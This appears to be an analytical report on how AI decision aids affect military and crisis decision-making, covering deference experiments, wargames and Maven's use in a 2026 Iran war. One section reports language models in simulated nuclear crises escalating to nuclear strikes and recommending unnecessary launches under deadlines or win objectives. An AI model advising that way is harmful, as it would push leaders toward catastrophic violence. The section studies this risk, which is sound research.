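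The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than one projected on a screen. Online, participants reversed their identification in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. This makes the results easier to apply to military software, most of which resembles the text box.

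Participants' view of the robot's ability mattered more. In the online version, they rated its skill at the task at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85. By the formula for disagreements, someone who believes an adviser is more accurate than they are should defer to it whenever they disagree. Participants mistakenly believed this about a robot whose opinions were worthless, and they had no way of finding out. They also deferred more often when they were unsure. In the laboratory, those who reversed their answers had started with an average confidence of 49 percent, compared with 66 percent for those who kept theirs.

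The experiment shows that people can defer heavily to an AI even with unlimited time, if they cannot use that time to gather more evidence. Once the symbol had disappeared, participants could not see it again, however long they thought about it. Extra time helps most when people can use it to learn something new, such as what a radar shows.

Participants were somewhat less willing to defer to the AI after identifying the place as civilian than after identifying it as hostile. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants took the task seriously and were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. They also stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting and recommend testing people with relevant expertise.

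### What officers say about AI, and what they do

By contrast, an experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias that many people fear, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants used a close replica of a real AI targeting aid, and their aversion was especially evident when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, the aversion decreased and participants evaluated the advice more thoughtfully.

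This evidence is valuable because the participants and the software were both much closer to those in a real military operation. But a soldier who rejects a strike that would kill many civilians may still trust the algorithm, accepting that the target is an enemy fighter but thinking the strike is wrong. Holbrook and colleagues' participants showed some of the same reluctance while trusting the robot far too much.

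Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare them for senior posts, about AI for strategic decisions. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary the features of imaginary systems and compare the answers to see how much each feature matters. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

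In *Trust but verify*, an article on AI in battle, Lushenko (2024) reports that service members doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a powerful rival. The experiment varied nine attributes of the technology, covering how the military would use it, for what outcomes and with what oversight (Modern War Institute edition).

These surveys are useful for learning what officers want from AI, and the officers are closer in rank to a president's advisers than any of the cadets. But the surveys measure attitudes rather than behavior, and an officer who says that oversight is essential may still accept a program's answer at four in the morning. In an experiment with younger cadets, what they said about a machine differed considerably from how they used its advice.

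Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an assistant in a simulated command center. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The more soldiers an option spared, the fewer people died in total, from 6 million deaths if all the soldiers were sacrificed to 4 million if all the civilians were.

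After the cadets had chosen, the assistant advised them to minimize total deaths. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot (48.8 percent) changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human (47.6 percent). But several of those with a robot questioned its moral competence, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." One cadet called the human assistant an idiot, but nobody questioned his capacity for moral reasoning.

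The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimize civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice the first time, 28 changed it again, including 16 who returned to their original choice. The first advice, which half the cadets had accepted, therefore had little lasting effect once they heard the other side. A leader has time to hear both sides in a crisis that lasts days, but may hear only the first recommendation during a missile attack.

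Because the dilemma has no correct answer, none of these changes counts as a commission error. Tossell and colleagues also had no group that answered three times without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds just because someone asked them again.

### Why the effects differ so much

| Study | Participants | Time limit | Main result | Human adviser for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
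| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | 10 or 7 seconds for the first answer | Changed 23% of answers after advice | Yes |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young civilians | 10 or 7 seconds for the first answer | Followed 8.3% (cadets) and 18.2% (civilians) of wrong AI advice | Yes |
| Tao | 113 people, mostly without expertise | 105 seconds | 31.4% launched with a trusted AI, 8.8% without AI | No |
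| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 in a laboratory and 423 online | None | Reversed 58.3% and 67.3% of identifications when the robot disagreed | No |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | None reported | 48.8% changed their choice for a robot, 47.6% for a human | Yes |

Part of the spread comes from how the researchers counted. Holbrook and colleagues based their percentages only on trials in which the robot disagreed, while Horowitz and Kahn included every round with advice. If the aircraft survey had also counted only disagreements, its 23 percent could be as high as 46 percent, which is closer to the 58 percent in the drone laboratory. Tao instead counted people who made one drastic decision, and the natural comparison is the extra 23 percentage points over the group without AI.

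The rest probably depends more on what participants could check than on the military setting. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the wings and tail with a guide, and they rarely followed wrong advice. In the drone task, they had only a faint memory of a symbol, and they usually deferred to the advice. Tao's participants were in between, with plenty of evidence but little time to read it. Civilian experiments also suggest that people rely on aids more when the advice is hard to verify.

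The advisers' track records also differed. Tao's AI had been right four times in front of the participants. The aircraft adviser came with only a sentence about its testing, and the robot had no visible record. The robot still had a great deal of influence, which suggests that a good record is not the main cause of deference. It also shows that a good record is not necessary, at least when people have little confidence in their own answers.

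### Machines or any adviser

The three studies that included a human adviser found little difference between human and machine. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of rounds with an AI and 6.1 percent with a human analyst. The figures for the young civilians were 12.1 and 11.1 percent. Neither gap was statistically significant.

In the full survey of 9,000 people, participants changed their answers most often on the advice of a human analyst who had been extensively tested and trained. When the adviser was still in training, they changed their answers more often for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may see even an unfinished algorithm as less prone to error than an inexperienced person. The most skilled participants, who got all five practice rounds right, changed about 24 percent of their answers for a well-trained human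 and about 20 percent for a well-tested AI.

This is consistent with one of Horowitz and Kahn's regressions, even though it estimates that AI advice increased switching by 4.5 percentage points. The regression compares the AI rounds with all other rounds, including about 10,000 in which participants had no advice and could not change their answers. The same calculation would have given about 4.6 points if people had treated human and AI advisers exactly alike.

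Tossell and colleagues had only 21 cadets in one group and 41 in the other, so their study could have missed a difference of about 25 points in either direction, despite the near-identical percentages. In both aircraft studies, the "human analyst" was only a sentence on a screen. A trusted colleague who sounds certain, or a general with a reputation, might have more influence than either adviser in these experiments.

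On present evidence, much of the apparent deference to machines is probably deference to advice from any source. It can still be automation bias, but the remedy would be different. If people believe a wrong analyst as readily as a wrong program, replacing the program with an analyst helps only if the analyst is wrong less often. On the Vincennes, for example, the officer who passed on a false report of a descending aircraft had heard it from a colleague.

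Repeating Tao's experiment with a human adviser would test this directly. One group would get the 67 percent warning and the recommendation from an AI that had been right four times, and another would get the same words from an analyst with the same record. If half as many people launched after the analyst's warning as after the AI's, researchers would need about 110 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A third group could get the 67 percent estimate without a recommendation.

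Even if people trust human advisers and software equally, software can spread an error more widely because many officers may consult the same program. Suppose five officers each consult a different analyst, and each analyst is independently wrong 10 percent of the time. All five analysts will be wrong in one case in 100,000. If the officers instead rely on one program with the same error rate, all five will get wrong advice in one case in ten.

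## Wargames and simulated crises

In a wargame, people play leaders, advisers or commanders in a crisis and face the results of their choices. Players usually have to persuade one another, and their opponent may surprise them, whereas the cadets and students in the earlier experiments mostly answered alone at a screen. Some games are for teaching and others are for answering a question, as Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie explain in War on the Rocks, and both kinds place people in complicated situations for which little real-world data exists. Rautenbach argues in *Play to prevent* that wargame players behave more like their real counterparts than people do in surveys or interviews, because their choices have consequences within the game.

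The same features make the results hard to interpret. If one team orders a strike and another does not, the reason may be the AI, a forceful player, the umpire or the opponent's last move. A laboratory experiment can average out such differences over hundreds of trials, but a game that occupies ten officials for a day produces a single outcome. Players also know that nobody will die. League and Dawson (2026), of the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games give players a strong bias toward action. This bias is a particular problem for studying decision time, since a real leader might use an extra day to do nothing.

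### An adviser that slows the meeting

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, invited experts on technology and on the region to work through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe offering the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system, including why it made its recommendations, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people around the table before trusting it.

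The assistant would have reduced the time needed to prepare options but increased the time spent checking. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect other delays. They had the experts consider a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, which officials would have to examine while the public demanded a tougher response. In another part of the scenario, intelligence suggested that China had put an AI deep into its decision-making and removed the human from the loop. The experts then found it very difficult to judge whether a Chinese move was deliberate. These two delays would affect even an American president who used no AI.

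The experts also foresaw the opposite problem, that the group could settle on the AI's view without hearing from its most experienced members. One compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, at the table. An analyst might hesitate to contradict a system that everyone thought was all-knowing, especially when time was short.

Both predictions can be right, because a group treats a new system differently from one it has trusted for years. The experts in the workshop had never used the assistant, knew nothing about its record and had time to ask questions. A National Security Council that had relied on the same system through several crises would have fewer questions. Both outcomes could even occur in one meeting, if officials spent an hour establishing that the system was well designed and then accepted its first recommendation with little argument.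 The meeting would be longer, but the officials would have examined the system more closely than their decision.

Suppose a group spends 90 minutes on questions about the system at its first meeting and 10 minutes at each later one, while the system saves 30 minutes of staff work every time. The group loses an hour at the first meeting and gains 20 minutes at each later one, so it breaks even at the fourth. Losing an hour at the start matters little in a blockade lasting weeks, but a missile attack allows only one meeting, so officials would have to ask their questions beforehand. Chivvis and Kavanagh therefore recommend hands-on training, which would teach officials where a tool works and where it fails. Training that showed only the successes would probably make the Kissinger problem worse.

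Deferring to an AI can make a group less accurate even when the AI is more accurate than any of its members. If five advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 84 percent of the time. If all five instead adopt the view of an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the group will be right only 80 percent of the time. Real advisers read the same intelligence reports, so their errors are not independent, and the majority's advantage is smaller or may vanish. Still, how much a group should defer to an AI depends on more than the AI's accuracy.

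Chivvis and Kavanagh also see ways an AI could counter groupthink, for instance by criticizing the group's preferred option or pointing out alternatives nobody has mentioned. That would take still more time but might lead to a better decision. They add that the agency that builds the system may gain influence over the outcome. The Defense Department has the most money for such projects, and an assistant built there might recommend different actions from one built elsewhere.

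The workshop was a discussion involving an imaginary assistant, and nobody timed groups with and without one. It still offers somewhat better evidence that AI could slow a meeting than that officials would defer to it, because the experts did stop to ask about the system but only predicted that officials would defer.

### What players hand over to a machine

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution has spent several years running games in which players must decide how much to let a machine do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, describes a version played by 107 national security experts. Working in teams, they advised an American president during a confrontation with China in the Taiwan Strait. The US Navy had a new AI weapon, and the teams had to recommend whether it should fire automatically or only find targets. The researchers varied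 what they told teams about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training with it. In the second half, the script had the president choose automatic fire, and the weapon misfired and killed Chinese personnel. The teams then recommended a response, with options ranging from preserving the status quo to an invasion.

The journalist Joshua Keating played a more recent version in the autumn of 2025, which he describes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026). The players, political staffers and China specialists in a Washington conference room, acted as the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission. In the scenario, American, Japanese and Australian forces were exercising near Taiwan, and the local Chinese commander asked for permission to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defenses of every Chinese ship in the region, tell friend from enemy and fire at threats.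 The hub was 95 percent accurate in tests but had never been in combat.

Keating's team turned the hub on but required a person to give the final order to fire. Every group in the game did the same and kept to that decision however dangerous the crisis became. A few days later in the scenario, the hub malfunctioned anyway, fired on an American ship and killed some of its crew. The United States began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the two countries came close to war.

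The players' caution was reasonable. If 95 percent accuracy meant that the hub misjudged one object in 20, it would make ten mistakes among 200 ships and aircraft. The players' refusal to give up the final order is also some evidence against the fear that officials will hand control to machines as soon as events speed up. But they had time to debate the hub's setting, and none of them had to decide whether to approve a shot with a real missile ten seconds away. The hub was attractive because it could save a few seconds when missiles were on their way, and an officer who had to approve each shot would use up some of those seconds.

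The game also tested whether people would let a machine fire, which is different from whether they would follow its advice. The misfire also can't show how much protection a human in the loop would give. It is scripted in the published version, so neither it nor the crisis that follows is evidence of how often such systems would fail.

### A rival whose machines are a mystery

In early 2023 CSIS ran a game about facing an opponent that has AI, which it describes in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, led a fictional nuclear power called Green State. Its rival, Purple State, threatened one of Green's allies. The organizers fixed all of Purple's moves in advance so that the crisis got worse in each of three rounds, from a standoff to limited strikes and then to widespread conventional attacks. They randomly divided the players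 into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that one group learned how capable Purple's AI was, while the other learned only that Purple had some.

The organizers did not measure how long players took, but players did discuss slowing the pace of events. Those who did not understand Purple's AI wanted more contact with its leaders and were willing to slow their own operations to leave room for diplomacy. Players who knew about the AI discussed attacking the part of Purple's network that supported its leaders' decisions, because they thought this would slow the crisis and give people a chance to respond. Such an attack could easily backfire, as CSIS warns that blinding a nuclear-armed rival might trigger an automatic launch system like the "dead hand" the Soviet Union built.

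The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. The group that was uncertain about Purple's AI was patient at first, but in the last round it chose significantly more aggressive conventional attacks than the other group. Its members defended these attacks as escalating to de-escalate.

The game can't show whether AI is inherently escalatory, because Purple had AI in both groups. CSIS treats the similar results in the early rounds as evidence that it isn't, but testing this would have required a third group facing a rival without AI. Each group also had only 14 or 15 people. With samples that small, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as 25 percent versus 75 percent on a yes-or-no choice, but they will probably miss much smaller ones. The players in each room also talked to one another,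 so one persuasive person could have produced the difference in the last round.

The aggressive response fits the result of an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg that Chivvis and Kavanagh describe. Participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon had accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. People may interpret a machine's mistake as intended by its owners.

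### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran wargames with no human players. Three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

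On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that Payne had scored from complete surrender (−95) to strategic nuclear war (1,000). The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. A major conventional offensive scored 80, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward 175, the first nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a threat to destroy cities 850. The side that took the more drastic action generally gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won outright.

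Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models were told that the game would end after a set number of turns (12, 15 or 20) and that the side with more territory would win.

| Measure | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, median of the highest level reached in each game | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2, average level per turn | 78 | 200 |
| GPT-5.2, share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
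| GPT-5.2, games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, average level per turn | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average level per turn | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed much under a deadline. The share of games with nuclear use is the most informative measure, because the averages depend on the numbers Payne assigned to each action, but it is based on few games. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. Two of the six were the two sides of its game against itself. If the appearances were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand.

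GPT-5.2 usually held back until the end, so its average escalation stayed far below its peak. In one game it chose a conventional offensive on turn 18 and a campaign of several nuclear strikes on turn 19, which surprised opponents that had learned to expect restraint. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war without choosing it. Payne had programmed random accidents that sometimes made an action more drastic than the player intended. In one game an accident turned a final nuclear warning into attacks on cities, and in the other an accident did the same to the nuclear campaign. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once, on the fourth turn.

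The deadlines may not have been the cause, since Payne used different stories for the two sets of games. The games without a deadline were about keeping allies and about a rising power challenging a declining one. In one game with a deadline, each leader was told that the enemy was about to launch and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another described a plot to overthrow the government and advised considering all options. A model might escalate in response to these instructions even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

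Some of the evidence still suggests that the deadline contributed to escalation. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games in a story about a race for mineral deposits, where neither country's survival was at risk. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that it was behind and that "there is no future turn to recover". Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike story without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate. These rounds provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison, but Payne gives no separate figures for them.

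A simple calculation shows why the end of a game would matter. Let g be what a player gains by escalating now, c the cost that the opponent could impose in later turns, and q the chance that there will be any later turns. Escalation pays when

g > q × c

In the middle of a long game q is close to 1, so a player has to take retaliation seriously, but on the last turn q is zero and any gain is enough to justify escalating. A president at the last moment to respond to a missile attack still has to consider the consequences, because the country will live with them. Payne's deadline ended the game as well as the time to act, so it made escalation look less dangerous than it would be for a real leader.

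The deadline also did not rush the models, because time was counted in turns instead of minutes and they went through the same steps of reasoning on turn 15 as on turn 1. The result therefore has more to do with how a deadline changes which actions seem worth taking, as one did for McNamara in 1962, than with having too little time to think.

### From playing a leader to advising one

One practical lesson from Payne's games is that a government that wants to use a language model for advice should test it with and without deadlines. A model that seemed cautious through a month of open-ended exercises might recommend something far more drastic once an officer typed that this was the last chance to act, and the officer might not realize that the sentence had changed the advice. Testers should also look at what the model leaves out. Payne's list contained eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture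 to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. A staff that asked such a model for options might get a list without any concessions.

Payne's results do not show that an AI adviser would push a president toward nuclear war. The models in those games made the decisions themselves and tried to win, whereas people decide whether to follow an adviser's suggestion and may ask for another. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that such abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. The three models Payne tested also differed greatly from one another, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones.

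Two studies from August 2026 asked models for advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a fictional country in the tenth and last round of a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, its leaders expected to win, and the enemy could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93 to 100 percent of runs, even when its side was already winning comfortably. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 abandons its restraint only when facing certain defeat, but its side did not face defeat here. The absence of future consequences would explain the results of both Payne's study and this one. However, Touchent tested only the final round, so the study can't show what GPT-5.2 would have advised with more rounds to come.

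Small changes in the instructions had large effects on some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than the one in Payne's games, recommended the unnecessary launch in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction for the model to write out all its analysis in English, the rate rose from 40 to 93 percent.

The other study found much more restraint. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 76 crisis scenarios and asked them to recommend anything from no escalation to a nuclear strike. Less than 2 percent of each model's recommendations were to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent. When the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible, GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear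 threats and strikes rose by 4.2 percentage points, a small change compared with the one in Payne's games. The researchers did not test the effect of a deadline.

Their most useful finding for a crisis staff is how often a model's answers varied when the same question was repeated. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers matched in only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. In 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Two officers who asked the same program the same question could bring the president conflicting advice. Asking five times would take only seconds, but the staff would then have to work out why the answers differed, which could use up much of the time the software had saved.

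League and Dawson offer one explanation for why some studies find much more escalation than others, which is that models may escalate more when they have to win. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries run by AI found ways out of a border crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models turned to nuclear war only when the organizers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they also let the models write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered. But their explanation is consistent with the other studies, since Payne's deadline games and Touchent's board game both had a winner and the benchmark did not.

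One proposed experiment would run a single model a few hundred times in a single scenario, with and without a set goal and with and without a menu of options. Adding a deadline to half the runs would test Payne's main finding with little extra work. Repeating the runs would not remove a bias built into the model, though, or show how people use its advice.

Researchers need human teams to measure how AI advice affects decision time. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a game in which players from NATO countries faced a Russian team run by AI, which kept up enough pressure to shape their decisions. An opponent like that could play the same way against many groups, removing one source of variation, but researchers would still need many players. Suppose the standard deviation in teams' decision times is 20 minutes and AI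 advice shortens the average by 10 minutes. Researchers would need about 64 teams with the advice and 64 without it to have a good chance of detecting the change. With five officials on each team, that makes 640 players, more than 20 times as many as CSIS had.

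## Military use of AI decision support in the field

Far more people already use AI decision aids in armed forces than any wargame could recruit. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that Maven, American software for intelligence and targeting, has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025. The software has saved these users a great deal of staff work, but this adds to deliberation only if they spend the saved time checking the results. A staff that finishes ten hours of work in one could instead act nine hours sooner or approve ten times as many actions.

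### How Maven turns sensor data into a target

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces, and the data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System for it. The following steps for striking a newly found target combine descriptions from CSIS and Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

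1. The software gathers data on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Maven's inputs include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.
3. An analyst checks the label and decides whether to pursue it.
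4. The software ranks the forces that could hit the target by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel, and the user picks one.
5. The request goes up the chain of command inside the same program. If a commander approves it, the order goes to the firing unit.
6. Sensors watch the result, and analysts record the damage.

Language models, until now Anthropic's Claude, help read documents, but accounts differ on how much else they do. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude as scanning and summarizing documents. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026), Claude also ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If so, a commander at step 5 may see a case that looks finished, with the legal argument already written.

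Step 3 provides most of the protection against a wrong label. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time, though this is an older figure and newer models have probably improved on it. At 60 percent accuracy, an analyst with 50 yellow boxes would have to find about 20 mistakes.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, gives the best argument that the software leaves more time for this work. He said in March 2026 that before Maven, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If a target took 100 minutes and the software cut the gathering from 97 minutes to 7, the analyst could use the 90 minutes saved in several ways.

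| Use of 100 minutes | Targets handled | Analysis per target |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 1 | 3 minutes |
| All the saved time goes to analysis | 1 | 93 minutes |
| The saved time is split | 5 | 13 minutes |
| All the saved time goes to more targets | 10 | 3 minutes |

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigor. That could be true even in the bottom row, where each target gets the same three minutes as before. But a commander who accepted five times as many targets, rather than ten times as many, could have given each one more than four times as much analysis.

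### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Many people regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in American military history.

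The finding is based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a visit to one exercise in June 2023. Probasco gives no count of targets or errors for either cell, and the system's details remain secret. Practice targets also don't hide among civilians as real ones do. A large gain is still believable, since people previously had to carry information by hand between systems that did not communicate.

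Probasco reports that 20 people did the targeting work of 2,000 about equally well. Kahn and colleagues cite the same study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting, but the comparison shows a saving in labor, and a smaller staff does not necessarily reach a decision any sooner. The Army could have kept 200 people and still cut the staff by nine-tenths, with ten times as many people to question each target as in the staff of 20.

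General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. Army leaders now hope that units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 did all that work, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be enough time to dismiss a farm truck, but it would not be enough to find out what a building is now used for.

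### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Using Maven, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the software. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after a month. By comparison, American forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on one night in February 2024. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, the 2024 strikes were the first individual strikes for which the US military publicly acknowledged using Maven. They were a limited response to a drone attack, so the difference in scale reflects the government's aims as well as its software.

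Commanders said the benefit was speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Kahn and colleagues cite reports that senior commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Critics say this speed leaves people too little time to judge, a complaint sometimes called decision compression. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence behind a target.

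Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 strikes gives 86 seconds per target, but this average is a poor guide to how long people reviewed each one. Many people worked at once, and they had examined many of the targets long before the war. Albergotti explains that Central Command keeps a list of fixed sites, compiled over decades and subject to review by military lawyers, and that people check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

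How long that last review takes depends on how many people do it, and the Pentagon has not published that number. If 20 reviewers each worked 24 hours over two days, they could give 1,000 targets about 29 minutes each. Two reviewers could give them about 3 minutes each. Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a 90 percent cut to the teams that help commanders avoid civilian harm, according to Michigan Public (2026). These teams help list schools and religious sites that forces must not strike, and they confirm that targets are actually military. Other people also review targets, so the cut does not mean that review time fell by 90 percent. But it is the clearest public sign of the government's priorities, because it removed people who check targets while the software was adding more.

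More strikes can cause more errors even if each strike is less likely to go wrong. If software halves the error rate but commanders order ten times as many strikes, the number of errors rises fivefold.

By July, Cooper had told officials in Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. This is only weak evidence that the saved time was used to carry out more strikes, since General LeMay made a similar remark during the Korean War. On balance, the evidence suggests that the United States used Maven mainly to strike more targets sooner. It doesn't show whether each target got less review than it would have in an earlier war.

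### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children, though the counts differ. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's elite military force. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

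American officials have confirmed to several news outlets that the United States was involved, but the government has not directly accepted responsibility. Most accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. Military Times cites CNN's report that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the missile's intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected its report.

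The dispute over AI's role began within weeks. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who had built the target list. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base was a fixed site that planners had selected in advance. Later in the year, officials familiar with the Pentagon's own inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to a summary in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

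All three positions could be true. Even if people built the faulty record and the software displayed it correctly, the reviewers may have skipped a check because no alert appeared. That would be an omission error, which doesn't require a malfunction. The reviewers would also have misunderstood the tool's purpose, since nobody has shown that Maven was meant to catch stale records. Palantir has since built tools that look for them.

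Accounts differ on what the planners thought they were hitting. Sources told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building was on the list as a factory, or that officials may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. If the mission is right, an old map was only part of the problem, because somebody also failed to verify newer intelligence.

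The public does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, moved it up the list or only stored its coordinates. It also does not know whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, which Albergotti says was available for sites that looked odd. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on March 12 whether AI had identified the school and whether a person had verified the target. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026.

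The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also said that President Trump's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time available to choose targets. The United States set the date of the attack, so the shortage of time resulted from human decisions rather than missile flight times. A later date or a shorter target list would have eased it without faster software.

It is uncertain how much extra time would have helped. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites Bloomberg's finding that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. A reviewer who spent another half hour rereading the targeting database would have found the same wrong answer, but comparing satellite photographs could have revealed the new walls, separate entrances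 and playground, and an internet search would have turned up the school's website.

Software could have done either check in seconds for all 1,000 targets, which is the strongest point in Albergotti's defense of AI. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so they don't get them. He thinks civilian casualties often come from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI copying current practice may only make the same errors faster.

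### Lavender and the choice of a threshold

Israel has used two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. Lavender searches large databases for suspected combatants. Early reports in 2024 described people approving its suggestions after only seconds of review. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

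Kahn and colleagues think the early account that reviews took only seconds was probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. Outsiders can't determine how long the reviews took without records of them. But the level of confidence required affects the length of a review, so commanders could have shortened reviews without ordering anyone to hurry.

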